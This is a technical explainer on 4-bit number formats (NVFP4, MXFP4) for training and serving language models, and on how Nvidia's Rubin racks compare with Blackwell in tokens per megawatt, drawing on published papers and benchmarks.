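The gain from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic at a site with limited power depends on how much rounding a language model tolerates. Trained models already run in four bits, and Nvidia has trained large models mostly in four bits with a small loss of quality. But measured speedups over 16-bit arithmetic are far below the fourfold gain in the chips' ratings.

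### Why fewer bits save energy

Like long multiplication on paper, a binary multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds the results. Two 4-bit numbers have 16 pairs of digits, so the circuit needs 16 AND gates to multiply them, plus 8 full adders and 4 half adders to add the products. Ho and colleagues count 6 transistors for an AND gate, 28 for a full adder and 12 for a half adder, which makes 368 for the whole multiplier. For n-bit numbers, the same design needs n² AND gates, n(n − 2) full adders and n half adders.

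| Bits | AND gates | Full adders | Half adders | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 224 | 16 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 64 | 48 | 8 | 1,824 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 368 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Halving the bit width shrinks a multiplier circuit by a factor of four or more, and the energy per multiplication should fall by about as much because fewer transistors switch.

Floating-point numbers need less circuitry than the table suggests, because the chip multiplies only their significant bits. It adds their exponents, which takes much less circuitry. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8 significant bits, counting a leading 1 that the format does not store. The usual 8-bit format has 4 and the 4-bit format has 2, so the number of bits to multiply halves each time the format's width does.

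Memory traffic falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Which saving matters more depends on how often the chip uses a number after loading it. At the 5.5 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM2 memory, loading a weight (one of the numbers a model learns) as 4.5 bits instead of 16 saves about 63 picojoules. The extra half bit is the weight's share of a scale factor, explained below. A 16-bit multiplication takes only about 0.21 picojoules, which is the most that cheaper arithmetic could save each time the weight is used. The chip therefore has to use each weight at least 300 times per load before the savings on arithmetic match those on memory traffic. Training easily reaches that level because it processes thousands of tokens (word fragments) together. A chip that generates text for a few users reuses each weight far less, so nearly all of its benefit comes from the shorter weights.

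The peak ratings of real chips have mostly doubled with each halving of the bits, following the proportional rule rather than the square rule. A likely reason is that a matrix unit's wiring delivers a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the width of the numbers only doubles how many arrive. The unit also adds up its products in 32 bits whatever the width of the inputs, so those adders do not shrink. The B300 and Rubin are exceptions, in Rubin's case because of its wider low-precision units.

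### Rounding a block of numbers to NVFP4

Four bits give 16 codes. In the formats that Nvidia and AMD support, one bit holds the sign, two hold the exponent and one holds the fraction, so the codes represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are so small that they would round to zero. Chips therefore divide each small group of numbers by a scale factor before rounding, and store the factor with the group.

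Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16. The company's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the conversion in three steps:

1. Divide 2,688 by the largest magnitude in the whole matrix. The result is the matrix scale, which the chip keeps in 32 bits. (2,688 is 6 × 448, the largest 4-bit value times the largest 8-bit value.)
2. In each block of 16 numbers, divide the largest magnitude by 6, multiply by the matrix scale and round to an 8-bit floating-point number. The result is the block scale.
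3. Divide the block scale by the matrix scale to get the block's step size. Divide every number in the block by the step size and round to the nearest of the values above.

Suppose the largest number in a matrix is 10.5, which makes the matrix scale 256, and the largest in one block is 0.84. Then 0.84 ÷ 6 × 256 = 35.84. The nearest 8-bit value is 36, so the step size is 36 ÷ 256 = 0.1406. The table shows six of the block's 16 numbers. Its last column shows the same numbers in MXFP4, a competing format.

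| Original | Divided by 0.1406 | Rounded | Value in NVFP4 | Value in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 5.97 | 6 | 0.844 | 0.75 |
| 0.68 | 4.84 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.75 |
| 0.57 | 4.05 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.50 |
| −0.30 | −2.13 | −2 | −0.281 | −0.25 |
| −0.08 | −0.57 | −0.5 | −0.070 | −0.125 |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest number barely changes, because the scale matches it to the format's largest value. The largest absolute error is at 0.68, which scales to a value in the wide gap between 4 and 6. The smallest number rounds to zero.

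To multiply two matrices, the chip multiplies the 4-bit codes, adds up the 16 products of a block, multiplies that sum by the two block scales and adds the result to a 32-bit total. The scales therefore add little arithmetic, but each one takes 8 bits shared by 16 numbers, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. Finding the largest value in a matrix also requires an extra pass through memory, which uses energy that is not included in any chip's rating.

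*FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025), from Intel and the Technion, tested this design by training a 350-million-parameter model with seven 8-bit scale formats and with block sizes from 8 to 128. NVFP4's scale format was one of the two best, while a format with only one exponent bit made training fail. Reducing the block size below 16 brought little further improvement.

### MXFP4 and Rubin's lookup tables

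MXFP4 is an open standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. It uses the same 4-bit codes as NVFP4, but 32 numbers share a scale, which must be a power of two. This takes 4.25 bits per number. In the example, dividing 0.84 by 6 gives a step of 0.14, which lies between the permitted steps of 0.125 and 0.25. Nvidia rounds the step up to 0.25 to avoid overflow, so 0.84 becomes 3.36 steps and rounds to 3. No number in the block can then reach the codes 4 and 6, so a quarter of the format's values go unused. The average error of the six numbers is 0.06 in MXFP4 and 0.03 in NVFP4, although MXFP4 has the smaller error on 0.68.

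Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and MXFP4. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 1.5 per cent higher than a BF16 model's with NVFP4 and about 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model, far more than its slightly smaller storage could save.

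Rubin adds a mode that stores weights in about three bits (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values that 512 weights share. The table takes 64 bits, or an eighth of a bit per weight, for a total of 3.125 bits per weight. The eight values need not follow a fixed pattern, so software can place them close together where a block has many similar weights. But one table has to serve 512 weights, while NVFP4 sets a separate scale for every 16. Which format is more accurate will depend on how well the software chooses the tables.

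This mode saves only memory. After looking up a weight, the chip multiplies at 8 bits, which on Rubin is half as fast as 4-bit arithmetic. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights take up 1,094 gigabytes in this mode, compared with 1,488 in MXFP4, which reduces the number of Rubin chips needed to hold them from six to four. The mode therefore suits text generation for few users, but it is poorly suited to training, partly because the chip cannot use it to read a weight matrix in transposed form, as the backward pass normally does.

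### Why training is harder than inference

Running a trained model takes one matrix multiplication per layer, between the weights and the layer's inputs. Training takes three, because a backward pass also computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs and how it depends on the weights. These derivatives, or gradients, are mostly tiny numbers with a few large outliers, and an optimizer adds up millions of small corrections that rounding can distort. When Nvidia rounded every layer to NVFP4 with no countermeasures, its models diverged early in training.

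The company's 2025 recipe has four parts:

- It leaves about 15 per cent of the large matrix layers, mostly at the end of the network, in BF16.
- It rounds gradients at random. A scaled value of 0.2 would always round down to 0, so that small corrections never add up. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 with a probability of 40 per cent and into 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.2.
- It spreads out outliers with a Hadamard transform, a matrix of plus and minus ones. If a block holds one value of 16 and fifteen zeros, the transform turns it into sixteen values of plus or minus 4, which share a scale without loss. Applying the transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.
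- It scales weights in squares of 16 by 16. The backward pass reads the weight matrix along its columns instead of its rows, and row-shaped blocks would give it differently rounded weights from those in the forward pass.

Even with this recipe, much of the training stays at higher precision. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model, the attention calculations, embeddings, normalization and output layer remained in 16 or 32 bits. The optimizer's master copy of the weights and the running sums of gradients stayed in 32 bits. "Four-bit training" therefore means four-bit inputs to most of the large matrix multiplications.

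### Training experiments up to 550 billion parameters

In January 2025, *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* reported that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with its FP4 method reached a loss of 1.97, almost 5 per cent higher than the 1.88 reached in BF16. The loss was higher even though the method kept gradients at higher precision and so sped up only one of the three multiplications.

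Chmiel and colleagues rounded the inputs to all three matrix multiplications used to train each linear layer to four bits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and it averaged 57.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for BF16. After another 20 billion tokens with the backward pass in BF16, it scored 58.8, slightly above a BF16 model trained on the same number of tokens. The group used Intel chips that lack four-bit hardware and simulated the rounding, so the results apply only to accuracy.

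Nvidia's main test was much longer, training the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with an 8-bit version. The gap in loss stayed below 1 per cent for most of the run and widened to slightly above 1.5 per cent at the end. Benchmark scores hardly differed overall. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, for example, the four-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62 per cent. The four-bit model was three points better on one set of mathematics problems and two points worse on another. It was also nearly three points worse on code, which Nvidia suspects is noise, but one run in each format is not enough to tell.

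The largest example is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, this took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times as many as the 12-billion-parameter test used. At three points in training, Nvidia branched off a copy, continued it in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with that of the NVFP4 run. The average gap was below 0.4 per cent, but Nvidia did not train a full BF16 version for comparison.

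That figure probably understates how much four-bit training harms the model. A branch starts from weights already trained in four bits for trillions of tokens, so the comparison measures only what a switch to BF16 can recover. The smallest gap, 0.03 per cent after the switch at 16 trillion tokens, is weak evidence about the effect of precision because both versions were becoming unstable.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's training broke down twice. The first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, occurred because Nvidia had reduced the precision of some gradient sums from 32 to 16 bits, a change it then reversed. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not help, which suggests that four-bit rounding was not the immediate trigger. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate immediately and shortened the run to 20 trillion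 tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives further evidence, from a smaller sister model, on whether the remaining loss gap matters. Nvidia switched a copy of the model to eight-bit arithmetic at 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so the company kept the four-bit version.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* by combining techniques from several earlier methods. They tested the result on two models over a trillion tokens. It narrowed the gap to BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 on a 30-billion-parameter model. When they put all layers of the smaller model into four bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often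 looked better at first.

*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model, trained at AMD with simulated MXFP4, that came within 0.2 per cent of the BF16 loss. Part of the improvement came from a fix for weights that flip back and forth between two neighbouring four-bit values while the master copy barely changes. However, the run covered only about 2 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that several differences between recipes appear much later in training, which is a reason for caution about the result.

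| Model | Tokens | Format | Loss above baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 100 billion | FP4, gradients higher | 4.8% (BF16) | *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* |
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | 1.5% (8-bit) | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% (BF16) | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30 billion, 3 active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% (BF16) | Agrusa and colleagues |
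| 20 billion | 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | 0.2% (BF16) | Wang and colleagues |
| 550 billion, 55 active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% (BF16 branches) | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

Researchers disagree about where the remaining gap comes from. Chmiel and colleagues point to the backward pass. They calculate the expected improvement from one training step, with the best possible step size, as

|g|⁴ ÷ 2(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)

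Here g is the gradient, H the curvature of the loss and σ² the variance of the rounding noise. As training converges, the gradient shrinks and the noise term dominates. Under simplifying assumptions, progress largely stops once a typical gradient entry falls below √3 (about 1.7) times the noise. In a 60-million-parameter model, raising the precision of the gradients closed the loss gap at once. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, higher precision in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did not help, but higher precision in the forward pass for the last 18 per cent of training cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent.

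Researchers also disagree about stochastic rounding. Nvidia calls it essential, but *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (Cim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that it stopped an 8-billion-parameter model from converging, as did a randomized Hadamard transform. A Hadamard transform without random signs worked. Cim and colleagues used MXFP4 rather than NVFP4, but the difference in format cannot fully explain the result, because Wang and colleagues used both random methods successfully with MXFP4. Cim and colleagues warn that four-bit recipes may not transfer from one model to another.

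### How much speed four bits have gained in practice

Measured training speedups are small. Cim and colleagues, using AMD chips that support four-bit arithmetic in hardware, completed each training step 20 per cent faster than in 8 bits. The model needed 8 to 9 per cent more tokens to reach the target, so the net gain was 9 to 10 per cent. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made a training run about 20 per cent faster than BF16, far short of the fourfold difference in peak ratings. Chmiel and colleagues had expected a speedup of about 85 per cent over BF16, extrapolating from experience with 8 bits.

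Part of the shortfall is arithmetic. If 16 per cent of the matrix work stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the total speedup is

1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4) = 2.7

Attention, normalization and communication between chips do not speed up either. If the Dory model's matrix multiplications really ran four times as fast, they would have accounted for only about 22 per cent of the BF16 run's time. More likely, they took a larger share, and converting numbers to four bits offset part of the gain. Small models like this one spend a larger share of their time on such overheads, so larger models should speed up more.

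The loss gap reduces the gain further. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter comparison, making up one percentage point of loss took 36 per cent more tokens. At that rate, closing the gap of 1.2 to 1.5 per cent to BF16 would take roughly 45 to 60 per cent more tokens, reducing a 2.7-fold speedup to between 1.7 and 1.9 for the same loss. This conversion is crude and applies to one model, and an owner who cares only about benchmark scores could reasonably ignore it. But for training, it seems safer to assume that moving from 16 to 4 bits doubles useful work per joule than that it quadruples it. This estimate uses speed as a proxy for energy because Cim and colleagues did not measure power.

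### Precision scaling laws

In 2024, before these large runs, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues tried to predict the cost of low precision in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. Ordinary scaling laws express a model's loss in terms of its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. Kumar and colleagues proposed that lower precision acts like a smaller model:

loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

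P is the number of bits, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. The full version has separate factors for the weights, the activations (the values passed between layers) and the attention cache. When P equals γ, the model performs like one with 63 per cent of its parameters. This figure rises to 86 per cent at twice γ and 95 per cent at three times γ. Removing the first few bits therefore lowers it only slightly, and each further bit removed lowers it more.

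"Scaling Laws for Precision" fitted a law relating a model's loss to its size, training data and numerical precision. The fit used more than 465 small training runs, with checks on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. For a given amount of computation, the best training precision was about 7 or 8 bits. The paper predicted that training precision would not fall below 4 bits, because models would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. It also found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more tokens it has trained on, so at some point extra training makes the rounded model worse.

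Later work has kept the idea of an effective size but changed the details. Castro and colleagues developed a four-bit training method called Quartet in 2025, and claimed in their paper's title that native four-bit training "can be optimal". In Quartet's version of the law, as Agrusa and colleagues summarize it, rounding errors in the forward pass reduce the effective number of parameters, and bias in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens. In Agrusa and colleagues' own experiments, better rounding methods cut the loss gap by up to 0.36 points without changing the number of bits, so a law based on bits alone is too simple.

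The large runs agree with part of the law. It implies that the loss from rounding shrinks as models grow, and the gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra was smaller than those Nvidia had seen in smaller models, though the comparison method differed. The gap right after the switch to BF16 was also almost the same at 5 and 10 trillion tokens. These results come from models trained in four bits, so they do not test the prediction about rounding models after training.

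### Below four bits

Using fewer than 4 bits would save energy by shrinking the multipliers and further reducing memory traffic. In the design above, a 2-bit multiplier needs 48 transistors, compared with 368 for a 4-bit one. Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, need no multiplier because the chip subtracts, skips or adds the other number. Each weight carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, and five fit into 8 bits. Shuming Ma and colleagues reported in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) that a ternary model with 3 billion parameters matched a 16-bit model of the same size.

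Their main comparison used 100 billion tokens, fewer than Agrusa and colleagues needed to rank four-bit recipes reliably. The activations stayed at 8 bits, so the chip still had to move and add 8-bit numbers, and training still relied on a high-precision copy of the weights. Ternary weights would therefore help most in work dominated by loading weights, which is also what Rubin's 3-bit mode is meant for.

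Training results are evidence against going much below four bits. Four-bit training already fails at scale unless some layers stay at higher precision, and Agrusa and colleagues think those layers need more than four bits can represent, whatever the rounding method. Using fewer bits would also bring diminishing returns. With the same 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number and a 1-bit format would take 1.5. Going from 4 bits to 1 would therefore cut memory traffic by a factor of 3, while the 32-bit sums would use as much energy as before. Nvidia's hardware reflects these limits. Blackwell's arithmetic formats stop at four bits, and Rubin goes lower only for storage.

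Lowering precision can bring only limited further gains. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and at most two more remain, from 4 bits to 1. If each doubled throughput, as halvings usually have, together they would quadruple it, which equals about four years of growth at 40 per cent a year. Gains may come sooner from using four bits for more of the network, since Nvidia still keeps around 15 per cent of it at higher precision.

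## Vera Rubin against Blackwell in work done per megawatt

Nvidia sells Rubin in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. It succeeds two Blackwell versions of the same design, the GB200 NVL72 and the GB300 NVL72, which uses the B300 chip. By the chips' ratings, Rubin at full power does 1.8 times as much four-bit arithmetic per watt as the GB200 and 1.4 times as much as the GB300. In tests of text generation, however, it has produced from about 2 to more than 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Most of this variation comes from how fast each user has to receive text and how old the Blackwell rack's software is.

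### How much of a megawatt reaches the GPUs

Epoch AI estimates where a data centre's power goes when all its equipment runs at its peak. For each watt of computing equipment, the facility needs 1.4 W in total, which covers cooling, lighting and conversion losses. For each watt of servers, the computing equipment needs 1.14 W, because switches and management computers also draw power. A server in turn needs 1.53 W for each watt of GPU, to run its processors, storage and internal links. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.44, so the GPUs receive about 41 per cent of the total. For a supply of one megawatt:

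| Equipment | Power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Cooling, conversion losses and lighting | 286 |
| Switches and management computers | 88 |
| Processors, storage and links inside servers | 217 |
| GPUs | 410 |

The ratio for cooling and losses is the average of two estimates, 1.44 for large data centres in general and 1.35 for sites with Nvidia's AI chips. The other two ratios come from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems. Real sites differ, particularly in cooling, where some chillers use twice as much power as others.

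With 410 kW of it going to GPUs, a megawatt can run 341 GB200s at 1,200 W each or 178 Rubins at 2,300 W each. The GB200s have a combined four-bit rating of 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the Rubins 6.2 × 10¹⁸. Rubin's 15 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at the chip therefore falls to about 6 × 10¹² for the whole facility.

This count is far below the 400 Rubins per megawatt in Nvidia's site plan. Epoch AI's method assumes that all the equipment draws its maximum power at once, while Nvidia relies on smoothing out peaks in power use. Applying the GB200's overheads to Rubin may also overstate Rubin's overheads, since processors and switches don't necessarily use more power when the GPUs do.

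Reserved power also differs from the power a site draws. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers will average 80 per cent of their computing capability in training but only 20 per cent in inference by 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated power. Benchmarks keep machines busy, so a service with uneven demand will produce fewer tokens per reserved megawatt than the results below indicate.

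### CoreWeave's test of a pre-production rack

In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, published the first measurements of a Rubin rack. The company ran DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and compared the rack with a GB200 NVL72. Each request was a single turn with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. CoreWeave measured output tokens per second per megawatt, including the power used by GPUs that only read prompts.

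When each user received 150 tokens per second, Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. CoreWeave's product page gives the GB200's output as 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt, which puts Rubin's at about 800,000. In energy terms, an output token took 12.5 joules on the GB200 and 1.25 on Rubin. (The headline of Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, gives the same token counts "at The Same 150MW", apparently confusing the speed per user with the power supply.)

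CoreWeave used the main known optimizations on both racks:

- NVFP4 arithmetic.
- Multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass.
- Separate groups of GPUs for reading prompts and for writing answers.
- Wide expert parallelism, which spreads the model's experts over many GPUs. Experts are sub-networks, and only a few of them process each token.

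The Rubin machine was an engineering sample from Dell, with no network linking it to other racks. Ibarra and colleagues, who describe the set-up for SemiAnalysis, had not independently verified the Rubin data.

A rough calculation shows how a tenfold gain can come from chips whose ratings differ much less. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion FLOP. With eight input tokens for each output token, the rack does about 670 billion FLOP per token of output. Using the GPU counts above:

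| Per megawatt | GB200 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 80,000 | 800,000 | 10 |
| Arithmetic done (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 0.053 | 0.53 | 10 |
| Peak four-bit rating (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 3.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Utilisation | 1.6% | 8.5% | 5.5 |

The percentages depend on Epoch AI's overheads and leave out the attention calculations, but the ratios are less sensitive to both. Higher peak efficiency accounts for a factor of 1.8 in Rubin's advantage, and the remaining factor of 5.5 comes from using more of that peak, although Rubin still used less than 10 per cent of its rated arithmetic.

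### The same results against newer Blackwell software

CoreWeave's baseline was a GB200 running software from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues instead compared the Rubin data with SemiAnalysis's own July 2026 measurements of Blackwell racks from InferenceX, its open benchmark of AI hardware. InferenceX normally divides output by the power of only the GPUs that generate answers, so the team recalculated its results using the power of all GPUs, as CoreWeave had done.

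| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin's lead over GB300, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | under 3 | near 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| Around 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | GB200 too slow | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 too slow | GB300 too slow |

Vera Rubin does about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much near 200. The lead then starts to narrow, and it rises to 5.4 times at 300 only because the GB300 can barely run at that speed. The article's opening gives 5.4 as Rubin's lead over the GB200, but its data include no GB200 result above 250 tokens per second.

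For an operator choosing between new racks, the July 2026 GB300 is the fairer comparison. The test may still have understated Rubin's advantage. It used DeepSeek R1, which is small by 2026 standards, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's larger and faster memory to help more with models of several trillion parameters and with long conversations. They also assumed the same cooling overhead for all the racks, although Rubin can run on coolant at 45 °C, which lets a purpose-built site do without chillers.

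### Why the lead grows with speed per user

A GPU works on a batch of answers in steps, and in the simplest case each step adds one token to every answer. In each step, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch, along with a separate stored context, the attention cache, for each user. A larger batch produces more tokens each time the weights are read, but the extra contexts make each step longer, so every user gets text more slowly.

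If memory is the bottleneck, the largest batch that still meets a given speed is:

users per GPU = (memory bandwidth × time per token − weights read) ÷ context read per user

Because of the subtraction, a faster memory can raise output by more than its own speedup. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a GPU must read 40 gigabytes of weights at each step, plus half a gigabyte per user. The GB200 reads 8 terabytes a second, and the GB300 is assumed to do the same. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second, or 2.4 times as much (Ibarra and colleagues give 2.8 times). The last column divides Rubin's lead by the ratio of rated power, 2,300 W to 1,400 W.

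| Tokens per second per user | Users per GB300 GPU | Users per Rubin GPU | Rubin's lead per GPU | Rubin's lead per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 133 | 432 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 80 | 304 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 150 | 27 | 176 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 175 | 11 | 139 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 112 | – | – |

At 200 tokens per second, each step can take at most 5 milliseconds. The GB300 needs all of that time to read the weights, which leaves no time to serve users, while Rubin has more than half of it left. Near the GB300's speed limit, Rubin's output per watt can therefore be many times higher, even though its memory bandwidth per watt is only about 1.5 times the GB300's.

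Real systems reach the limit more gradually because an operator can spread the weights over more GPUs. Each GPU then reads less per step, but the GPUs have to communicate more. This may be why the measured lead levelled off near 4. At low speeds, the batches are so large that arithmetic or memory capacity becomes the bottleneck instead of bandwidth, so the lead should move toward the ratio of the peak ratings. The measured lead there is about 2, not far above the 1.4 to 1.8 that the ratings give for the GB300.

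CoreWeave's figures also point to batch size. At 150 tokens per second per user, the GB200's 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt are enough for 533 users, or 1.6 per GPU. The same calculation gives 30 users per Rubin GPU. Rubin also reaches a limit at higher speeds. Ibarra and colleagues give its output per megawatt as 96,446 tokens per second at 300 tokens per second per user, and 70,703 at 350. At 300, each GPU serves fewer than two users and a token takes about 10 joules, nearly as much as on the GB200 at half the speed. An operator who replaces GB200s with Rubins can use the same power to serve ten times as many people at 150 tokens per second, or about 60 per cent as many at 300.

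Memory reads account for only about 0.9 of those 10 joules, based on reading 37 billion weights of 4.5 bits at the 5.5 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM2, even if each read serves only one user. Most of the rest is probably power reserved for hardware that is waiting. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agent queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, because their outputs are longer and a machine can serve fewer of them at once.

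### How much of the gain was software

Blackwell also improved between the two baselines. Near 200 tokens per second, Rubin's output per megawatt was 6 times that of the 2025 GB200 and 4 times that of the July 2026 GB300, so Blackwell's had risen by a factor of about 1.5. At 150 tokens per second, the same calculation gives a factor of between 2.5 and 5.

Those factors mix new software with the change from GB200 to GB300. Ibarra and colleagues' cost figures allow a cleaner comparison, because they cover the same GB200 hardware at both dates:

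| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200, 2025 | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200, July 2026 | GB200's gain from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | just over 2 | about 1.5 | about 1.4 |
| 150 | near 8 | between 1.5 and 3 | 2.7–5.3 |
| 200 | about 5 | about 3 | about 1.7 |

Since the hourly cost of a GB200 is the same in both comparisons, the last column is the increase in tokens per GPU. This increase is close to the gain per megawatt, which suggests that nearly all of Blackwell's improvement came from software. At 150 tokens per second, where CoreWeave reported its tenfold lead, a year of software work on the old racks brought roughly as large a gain as the move to new ones.

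Other benchmarks also show large software gains. In MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, CoreWeave doubled its earlier DeepSeek R1 result on GB300s without adding hardware. For MLPerf's training tests of November 2026, Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports software gains of 20 to 85 per cent on unchanged Nvidia machines and about 20 per cent on AMD's.

In September 2026, the best DeepSeek R1 result per accelerator in MLPerf was 5.7 times that of a year earlier, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026). MLCommons attributed the gain to a combination of new chips, lower precision and better software. Nvidia said Rubin delivered up to 2.5 times the GB300's performance on that model. If Rubin set the record, other changes account for a factor of about 2.3.

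Rubin's software will improve too. The chip can run the low-level routines written for Blackwell, which made the first tests easier, but programmers have yet to tune most of them for Rubin. CoreWeave's test apparently did not use Rubin's feature for skipping zeros. If Rubin gains as much from software as the GB200 did, its output per megawatt at moderate speeds would rise by another factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.7. The GB300's software will also improve, so Rubin's lead may grow by less.

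### Later tests with coding agents

SemiAnalysis has since moved its main comparison to AgentX, a part of InferenceX that replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The replay keeps the original pauses while the agent runs tools, and the context grows with every turn. The old test, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, remains available in maintenance mode. AgentX did not include Rubin when it launched in August 2026.

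That month Nvidia published its own AgentX measurements for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 160 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. A later SemiAnalysis study, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*, found that Rubin would generate about 39 per cent more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 configuration, and up to 67 times the throughput for the same total cost at 170 tokens per second. The revenue figure depends on assumed token prices, but it compares each machine in a favourable setting. The 67-fold lead is probably so large because the GB300 can barely operate at that speed.

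MLPerf's new benchmark for agents, published in November 2026, shows this effect in detail. Nvidia compared the racks on Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user:

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Queries at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Output (tokens per second) | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kW) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Queries per GPU | 1 | 32 |
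| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 |

Rubin did 11 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 and 28 times as much per GPU, though MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result. The GB300 was serving one query per GPU, so few queries shared each read of the model's weights. The power figures also look inconsistent. They come to 3.15 kW per Rubin GPU, well above the chip's maximum of 2.3 kW, but only 1.25 kW per GB300 GPU, below that chip's rating of 1.4 kW. If the GB300's figure leaves out power that Rubin's includes, Rubin's true lead per kilowatt is larger.

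Poorly tuned software can widen such gaps. On AgentX, Nvidia measured the GB300's lead over the older H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4-Pro and up to 80 times for Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis explains that nobody had written the routines the H200's generation needs to serve Kimi K3 quickly, so part of the 80-fold lead comes from missing software.

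Early production use suggests smaller gains. According to the Russian news report *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, got up to 4.8 times as many tokens from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, throughput per GPU was 3.8 times as high. Dividing by the ratio of rated power, 2,300 W to 1,200 W, gives up to 2.5 times as many tokens per watt and 2.0 times the reinforcement learning throughput per watt.

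### Smaller gains in training

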